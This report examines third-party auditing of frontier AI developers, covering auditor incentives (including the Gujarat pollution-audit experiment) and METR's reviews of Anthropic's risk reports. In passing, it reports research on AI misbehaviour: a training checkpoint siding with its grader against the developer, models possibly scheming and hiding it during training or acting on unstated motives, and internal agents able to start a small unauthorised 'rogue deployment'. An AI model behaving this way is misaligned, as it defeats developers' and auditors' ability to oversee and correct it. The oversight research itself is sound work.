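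A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still carry it out as part of an agent, which is a system that takes many steps and uses other software. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. An audit of the model alone could therefore be too lenient or too harsh.

The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without the public version's filters. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

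They suggest that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when the company changes something important. They also want auditors to check fast-changing parts more often, as Gomez and colleagues proposed for internal audits. This would address drift reasonably well. Portfolio blindness is harder to address, because auditors can't examine a system they don't know about, and below AAL-3 they mostly rely on the company to tell them which systems it has.

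### What auditors could see in December 2025, and what has changed

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed outside testing of frontier AI as of December 2025. They relied partly on their own experience because little about these arrangements is public. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A few received models early, though seldom more than a few weeks before launch, and some had only days for testing.

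The deepest auditing arrangements they knew of were still quite shallow, consisting of testing through an API (a connection that lets other software query the model), some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions trained without the usual refusals, one staff interview and the company's private assurances on particular points. They knew of no explicit assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

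Companies also limited how many questions evaluators could send, or updated the model halfway through a test, which invalidated the earlier results. Some providers substituted a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling anyone. Developers often declined to rule out training on the test questions, and such training could ruin those questions for future audits.

A pilot in August 2026 tackled this last problem. Google DeepMind (2026) announced that outside organisations had begun testing one of its Gemini models on confidential questions. The testers included AVERI, a research institute that Miles Brundage runs, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The tests ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Each side had to approve the code before it ran. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind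 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes several limits of the pilot. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was the cheapest in its family and small enough to run on one chip. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped confirm that the enclave was genuine. The partners published their method but no safety score. Encryption slowed computation by less than 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which should get cheaper with practice.

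In the pilot, AVERI sent in prompts and graded the answers. This was still black-box testing, though protecting the questions made it more trustworthy. The same technology could presumably let auditors run code on a model's internals without seeing its weights, which would be close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

Auditors have also started to ask for access to training. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that a model might start to scheme against its developer partway through training and learn to hide it before the final version, the only one most outsiders test. It wants auditors to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs, and hopes to carry out these assessments itself. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo tested versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training. In one scenario,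 a late version sided with whatever was grading it, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This shows that a model's behaviour can change a great deal during training, but not that bad behaviour becomes hidden by the end, since the later version behaved worse.

Developers can still exclude training from what auditors examine. METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident involving the company's AI agents, but the agreed terms excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. None of these exercises in 2026 combined the months of work, grey-box access and wide-ranging staff interviews that AAL-2 requires.

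### Government or private auditors?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared how nine industries divide auditing between government and private firms. All but one of the cases came from the US. It found that governments do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks are poorly understood, and where auditors need expensive tests or sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government supervises the auditors.

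Stein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They want public bodies to be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for the most serious dangers, such as threats to national security. Private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box tests, under public supervision.

Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a larger role because they think most governments would struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI, since a government that already regulates the industry could use audits for political ends. They still want governments to set standards for auditors and punish negligent ones, and they expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement. The main disagreement is over who should do the deepest tests of models in the next few years.

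The industry comparison can't settle this, because Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure how well it works. Aviation has a strong safety record, but it also had the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which Brundage and colleagues attribute partly to regulators letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. A government can be formally in charge of auditing and still leave the difficult parts to the company. But a government, unlike a nonprofit, can compel a company to admit auditors, which seems a strong reason to involve it where developers are reluctant to give deep access.

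Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They scaled the number of government auditors in other industries to the size of the US AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200 staff, from aviation 600 to 900, and from cybersecurity at nuclear plants 1,250 to 2,000. They call these figures rough approximations, and the AI industry is much larger now than it was in 2024. Even the UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest bodies of its kind, has a technical staff near the low end of these estimates.

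## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) repeats one argument for external auditors, that they could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff. But an external auditor also has a conflict of interest if the company it audits chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year.

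The six developers that promised the White House they would hire external auditors seem free to do so on these terms. Their agreement names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Desai complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that it also doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules.

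### How paying for an audit can distort it

An auditor can please a client without inventing anything, by leaving an awkward test out of the scope, accepting a doubtful explanation or calling a serious fault minor. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Nonprofits face similar pressure because they need access to the next model. A developer can also shop around, and its chances of finding a lenient auditor rise with each one it approaches.

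Auditors need a good reputation, because approval from a firm that approves everyone eventually becomes worthless. This is the usual defence of letting companies choose and pay their auditors, and it has some merit, but credit ratings suggest that reputation is not enough. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

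### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also ran what is probably the best test of whether changing these incentives makes auditors more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, for two years from 2009.

Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

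Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants under the old system said they paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly moved about half to a new system and left the rest on the old one.

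| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat rate of about $900 |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely readings matched the re-checks |

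Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants on the old system, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pollutant at the same plant, usually taken within weeks of each other.

Auditors on the old system fabricated results on a large scale. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and droplets) in boiler exhaust, but 59% of the re-checks were over the limit. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

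The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year), and they reported more pollution at the plants on the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

### Did the plants pollute less?

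About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants on the new system emitted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%.

Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants on the old system account for part of the average difference between the two groups. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

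This fits how the regulator punished plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. Plants less than 50% over the limit faced these penalties less than 10% of the time. Once audits became more accurate, the worst polluters had much more to fear than the rest, and they made nearly all the reductions.

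The experiment is strong evidence that better auditing can improve what auditors examine, but it provides little evidence about the effect of publishing audit reports. Auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, and plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. The explanation doesn't involve public pressure or customers' choices.

### Which part of the reform worked?

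The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There are some clues about two of them. Reported pollution at plants on the new system jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began. On the old system, auditors became more accurate after a re-check at one of their plants. But neither comparison was randomized, so something else might explain these results.

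Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors will keep competing to be lenient. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Without re-checks, a dishonest auditor can pocket the extra pay. The Gujarat experiment didn't show that changing the source of payment is enough.

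Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and put them in place in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Plants still pay for their audits, but software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor an official can influence the choice. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random but do not require anyone to publish the reports, an omission that two law students criticise in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. It is unclear how well Gujarat's reform has lasted. The experiment covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

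### How far does this carry over to AI?

AI developers and Gujarat's factories have a similar reason to prefer lenient auditors, and AI auditors have no obvious protection from that pressure. But the two cases differ in several important ways.

A reform like Gujarat's might have a smaller effect on AI auditing, because Gujarat's old system was so bad that it left a lot of room for improvement. Auditors there charged less than it cost to take the measurements. Nobody has shown that frontier AI auditors fabricate results. If they are biased, the bias is more likely to affect what they test and how they word their conclusions.

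Pollution is also much easier to re-check than an AI developer's safeguards. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Two honest AI auditors could easily disagree about whether safeguards are adequate, and if their pay depended on agreeing with a second team, they might learn to give conventional answers. Re-checks would work better for well-defined tests, provided the developer kept the exact version of the model available.

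Another problem is that there are few specialist AI auditors. The Gujarat researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, but a draw for an AI developer might involve only two or three qualified firms. Random assignment could still stop the developer from picking its favourite. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where a client's business takes a long time to learn, as it surely does in frontier AI.

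Gujarat's plants and AI developers differ most in the penalties they face. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the utilities of about one in ten plants in the sample. A developer that gets a bad report under a voluntary agreement faces nothing comparable. The finding that auditors respond to incentives therefore seems more likely to apply to AI than the finding that the companies they audit improve.

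### Facebook's privacy assessments

A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the company's privacy controls from February 2015 to February 2017 were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

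In December 2015, in the middle of that period, *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data harvested from Facebook users. An academic had collected it through a personality-quiz app, which also gathered information about the users' friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle the FTC's allegations that it had violated the 2012 order.

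The Facebook case doesn't establish that the company's payment led to the clean report, because an assessor who relies on management's account of its controls can miss a serious failure no matter who pays. The 2019 settlement addressed both possible causes by requiring assessors to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying primarily on what management told them, and by letting the FTC approve and remove them. The power to remove assessors is useful only if the FTC examines their work. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but auditors there still made up readings.

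### The pymetrics audit

The pymetrics study that critics refused to call a third-party audit tried more carefully to manage the conflict of interest. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's software, which scores job candidates on how they play a set of games. They checked whether it correctly applied the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

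Pymetrics paid for the audit, which its software passed, but the researchers had secured the right to publish their findings whether or not they were favourable. The company would first get time to fix any problems. The researchers could also inspect the source code, so they did not have to rely on the company's description of its software.

These safeguards are better than a promise to be objective, and they directly address the risk that a client will hide a bad result. But they can't prevent an audit from having a narrow scope. This audit did not test whether the games identify people who would be good at the job, which an applicant might reasonably consider the more important question. Because pymetrics passed, nobody found out how the safeguards would have worked if the report had been damning.

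### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Disclosing financial ties is the easiest remedy. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, has published a standard that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Readers who learn of a conflict can then treat the findings more sceptically, as people often do. But disclosure does little to change the auditor's incentives, because the client can still hire a different auditor.

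Some rules in other industries treat an audit firm's independence as threatened if a single client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist AI auditors could stay below these thresholds, because there are so few frontier developers to work for, and suggest that a higher one may be necessary. An auditor could also take on other kinds of client.

Another difficulty is that many AI experts own shares in a company they might audit. Former employees often can't sell theirs quickly because the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company being audited and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

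Gomez and colleagues proposed cooling-off periods for internal auditors. These could also apply to people who move in either direction between a developer and an outside auditor, making it harder for auditors to go easy on a former colleague or a prospective employer. India's new rules are stricter in one respect, because they bar auditors from any project with which they or their firm have personal, financial or professional links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. None of these measures would have fixed Gujarat's old system, because the main problem there was that auditors needed the plants' business.

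### Paying auditors from another source

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the auditee pay. The payer could be an insurer or a business that uses AI in high-stakes work. A regulator could run a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, or an independent body could collect a levy from the whole industry. They don't recommend any of them because there is so little evidence, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Under the White House agreement, developers will still hire their own auditors.

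Insurers are an attractive option for hiring auditors because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about losses they would have to cover, so they have less reason to pay for a thorough search for dangers that their policies exclude, or that could cause a catastrophe too large for them to pay the claims.

Whoever pays, someone other than the developer should probably choose the auditor. A levy that let each developer spend its share on the firm it preferred would keep much of the original conflict of interest. Giving the choice to independent directors would be a modest improvement. Stan reported that the six developers aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the developers are keeping their promises. Such a committee could also appoint the auditor, for the same reason that internal auditors should report to the board.

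### Accreditation and a body to inspect auditors

Accreditation means a recognised body confirms an auditor's competence and impartiality. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI, with several tiers and extra qualifications for specialists. Desai also supports accreditation where appropriate, along with minimum qualifications and independent reviews of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary also by someone in the business, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

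Both commentators have a commercial interest in accreditation, since it can keep out new competitors as well as bad ones. But cheap, worthless audits did drive down prices in Gujarat. The auditors there were already certified, however. A certificate shows that someone knows how to do the work, and the Gujarat auditors showed they knew how when their incentives changed.

This is why Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An AI equivalent would be a nonprofit with government backing that sets standards, inspects audits, fines negligent firms and withdraws their credentials. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether they reached the same conclusion, much as the engineering colleges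 did in Gujarat.

Of the proposals that let developers hire their own auditors, this seems the most promising, because auditors would have something to lose by being lenient. It would need legislation and inspectors who understand frontier AI. The industry could also gain influence over it, so Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing.

### Does independence cost too much expertise and speed?

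The main objection to strict independence is that it may leave nobody to do the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that Illinois's new AI safety law, which has its own independence rules, requires a profession that doesn't exist. As with internal audit, many of the obvious recruits have worked for the developers. An auditor picked at random would also need time to learn a developer's systems, and the developer might release another model in the meantime.

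An audit team could have different independence rules for different members. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, while a lead auditor without such ties takes responsibility for the conclusions. The lead would have to understand the work well enough to challenge the specialist, or the arrangement would be a formality. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to test a company's controls, and neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

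Standard contracts and multi-year assignments would save some of the time developers and auditors now spend on negotiation and preparation. The extra cost may also be worth paying. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, though they stress these figures rest on strong assumptions.

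The objection is still stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat, where many firms could measure pollution and only needed a reason to do it honestly. If governments demand more AI audits than qualified people can carry out, even independent auditors will be tempted to cut corners. That risk is a good reason to start with the most advanced developers and expand as more auditors qualify, but a weaker reason to let those developers choose their own auditors, because a shortage of experts does not make the developer the right one to choose among them.

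## How is an audit report produced, and how much of it is published?

The contract that appoints an auditor usually also determines how much of the audit others can read. Developers rarely publish these contracts, but METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, has explained in unusual detail how it produced a series of reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR's access grew a great deal over that time, but by the end Anthropic was removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

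Nearly all of these reports review something Anthropic had written about its own risks. Anthropic could remove passages both from its own risk report and from METR's review of it.

### From contract to publication

The auditor and the company first agree which systems and risks the audit will cover, what the auditor may see, and who can change or block the report. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic read METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) before publication. METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the review for leaked secrets but would not approve or reject its conclusions. Anthropic asked for no changes, but an auditor with a harsher verdict would want that understanding written into the contract.

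Next, the auditor gathers evidence. METR received a draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August 2025 and sent the company an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or deny. One was that METR knew of every special tool or setting needed to bring out the model's full abilities. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The checklist is clever because a company that wants to hide something has to make a false statement rather than just stay silent. But one interview is a weak test of whether the statements were true.

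While drafting, the auditor has to show which criticisms matter. METR calls a problem "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, "significant" if it adds real uncertainty but would not change the conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably change the conclusion. Without these grades, a reader might assume that a long list of criticisms means a failed audit.

The company then reads the draft and points out factual errors. Auditors sometimes misunderstand things, and a company often answers a criticism with evidence it had not shared before. But the company can also use this stage to talk the auditor out of an awkward finding. Readers of the final report can't tell which happened unless the auditor publishes the earlier draft or lists what changed.

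The company also decides what to redact. METR assesses Anthropic's redactions by checking what kind of information is missing, whether the company's stated reason is accurate, whether the benefit of secrecy outweighs the harm to the public, and whether the missing passage is material, meaning that it bears on a disagreement between METR and the company. The materiality check is probably the most useful to readers, who can't see the missing passage but can learn from the auditor whether the conclusion depends on it.

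Auditors don't always explain redactions in the report itself. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR stated that redactions had not affected its conclusions. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed them in an online comment: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. The list is reassuring, but METR should have included it in the report.

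An audit report may exist in several versions by the time any of it is published. The company's board and senior managers can usually read the full report. A regulator gets whatever the law entitles it to, which varies by jurisdiction, and anything the company volunteers. The public normally gets the shortest version.

### What a usable report contains

A published report is usable if readers can tell what the auditor did and how much to rely on the result. The table gives examples from a hypothetical audit of a medical chatbot.

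| What to state | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We audited the chatbot." | "We tested its advice about medicines. We did not test its advice about mental health." |
| Version tested | "The latest version." | "The version released on 3 March, with the same filters that patients get." |
| Access | "The company cooperated fully." | "We could send questions and read answers. The company refused our request for training data." |
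| Methods | "We tested it rigorously." | "Two pharmacists wrote 1,000 questions and graded the answers separately." |
| Level of assurance | "We are confident in our findings." | "Limited. We had three weeks and took the company's incident records on trust." |
| Conclusion | "The chatbot is safe." | "It gave one dangerous answer, and the company's limit was two." |
| Conflicts of interest | "We are independent." | "The company paid us and could delay publication by 30 days." |
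| Redactions | "We have omitted some details." | "The company removed two passages about its filters. Neither affects our conclusion." |

Most of these take a sentence or two, so lack of space is rarely the reason an auditor leaves them out. The version needs particular care when the auditor is examining a document, because the company may rewrite the document during the audit, as Anthropic did in each of METR's first two reviews.

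### The pilot review, October 2025

METR saw the full draft of Anthropic's report, the company's internal review, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main reservation was that the model might be able to act on bad motives without stating them in its written reasoning.

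Anthropic's redactions were fairly small and covered how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR's public confirmation of this gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been removed. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance.

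The only redactions that METR considered material concerned whether the newer models were dramatically more capable than their predecessors. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary to the public version. In it, Anthropic disclosed that METR had received an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, but not the estimate itself. METR could not verify the estimate directly and relied on Anthropic for it, so on this point the public was relying on both.

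Anthropic revised its report a good deal during the review. The most important revision corrected the misunderstanding about the model's training that METR's questions had uncovered. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. The drop shows that Anthropic's document improved, but not that its models did, since a company can resolve many criticisms of a risk report by explaining itself better.

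### Two versions of one review, March 2026

METR handled revisions more openly the next time, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It received a draft of Anthropic's report on 11 February and sent its criticisms two weeks later. Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March, and METR then published a review of each version. The second review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and an appendix listed them all, so readers could see which criticisms Anthropic had answered.

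METR recommends that readers use the first review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. That seems right for readers who want to know how well Anthropic assesses its own risks without help, but the second review is more useful for deciding whether to believe the report Anthropic eventually published.

This time METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

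Anthropic removed five passages from its public report and gave a reason for each in a footnote. It said it removed four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the reasons were mostly fair, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Without METR's comments, readers could not have discovered either point.

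Anthropic had the power to redact METR's review too, and to veto it, but it did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. It told readers about the change and said that it did not affect any major conclusion.

Private messages left a larger gap in the public record than redactions did. Anthropic used them to answer several criticisms, which METR then withdrew or downgraded because of information that appears in neither document. In one message, Anthropic admitted that an experiment in its report had methodological problems. METR found this slightly reassuring about the model, which had probably scored lower than reported, but was slightly more concerned that the other experiments might also have undetected problems. METR marked the places where private messages had changed its mind, but did not assess whether Anthropic should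 have included the information in its report.

### The miscounted survey, May 2026

In May METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's work, the section of its February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its tests had become too easy to be informative.

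Anthropic's report contained no marked redactions for METR to assess, but readers could not see most of the evidence because Anthropic had only summarized it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private supplement that contained the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with employees, an internal review, and some results from monitoring the pace of the company's research.

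Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but the supplement showed that five of them had initially given a more worrying answer than the rest and that Anthropic had gone back to them to clarify. Four then confirmed that they thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a "no".

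The survey had other problems. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so an answer from someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model would soon match a junior researcher would have counted as evidence that it wouldn't. The heading of one table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged employees towards reassuring answers.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because METR's own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field. A headline could accurately report either conclusion and leave out the other.

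METR again published two versions, but this time it wrote the second before Anthropic had made the changes. The second version assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result, and dropped that criticism along with a minor one. METR promised another update if Anthropic's new text changed its opinion. Anthropic still had a veto and the right to redact, but METR reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing.

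The case is a good argument for outside auditors, because nobody could have found the miscount by reading the public report. It also shows that the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been, since a company can publish a report with no redactions and still keep nearly all the evidence private.

### The Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026

METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on the industry.

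METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the terms of METR's reviews for Anthropic. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. METR was not reviewing a company report, so there was none to correct.

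Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without METR telling anyone. Companies could remove or anonymize non-public details about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. It says companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

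METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected both the design of the project and how hard it objected to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is a sensible way to get four competitors to take part, but a customer would have learned very little about which of them was the most careful. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards in future.

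### More access and more redaction, autumn 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was much longer than its predecessors. It had more than 60 pages on misalignment alone (the risk that the company's models would pursue aims it did not intend). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

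The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

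According to a statement at the top of METR's review, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR made minor changes after feedback without altering its conclusions. Anthropic had released its own report about two months earlier. Until the review came out, the public had only that report's more flattering evidence about the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under the old terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the team had six members, who received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

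METR published the first results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

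METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

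The public could check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

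Evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models is bound to be more commercially sensitive than most evidence about how they behave, so withholding more of it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. An auditor who sees only what customers see can publish nearly everything, but one with deeper access will often have to leave out many of the company's most valuable secrets.

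### When the company writes the summary

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differ in how they describe AI's effect on the speed of its research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

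Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR, an outside organization, found the problem because it had read both versions and could describe the difference.

Readers had less protection in the case of HireVue, which made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read its audit. HireVue had hired ORCAA, a consultancy that audits algorithms, to examine its hiring software. HireVue announced in a January 2021 press release that the auditors had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the report, objected that it supported a much narrower claim. ORCAA had examined only the software's use in assessments for people early in their careers, and not the facial analysis that had drawn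 most of the criticism of HireVue.

The audit may have been competent, but most people would see only the press release, and anyone who wanted to compare it with the report had to accept restrictions on discussing what they found. METR, by contrast, writes and publishes its own summaries. An auditor could get much of the same protection by insisting on a short public statement, in its own words, of the audit's scope and conclusion, even when the rest of the report stays private.

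### Secrecy and the reader's need to check

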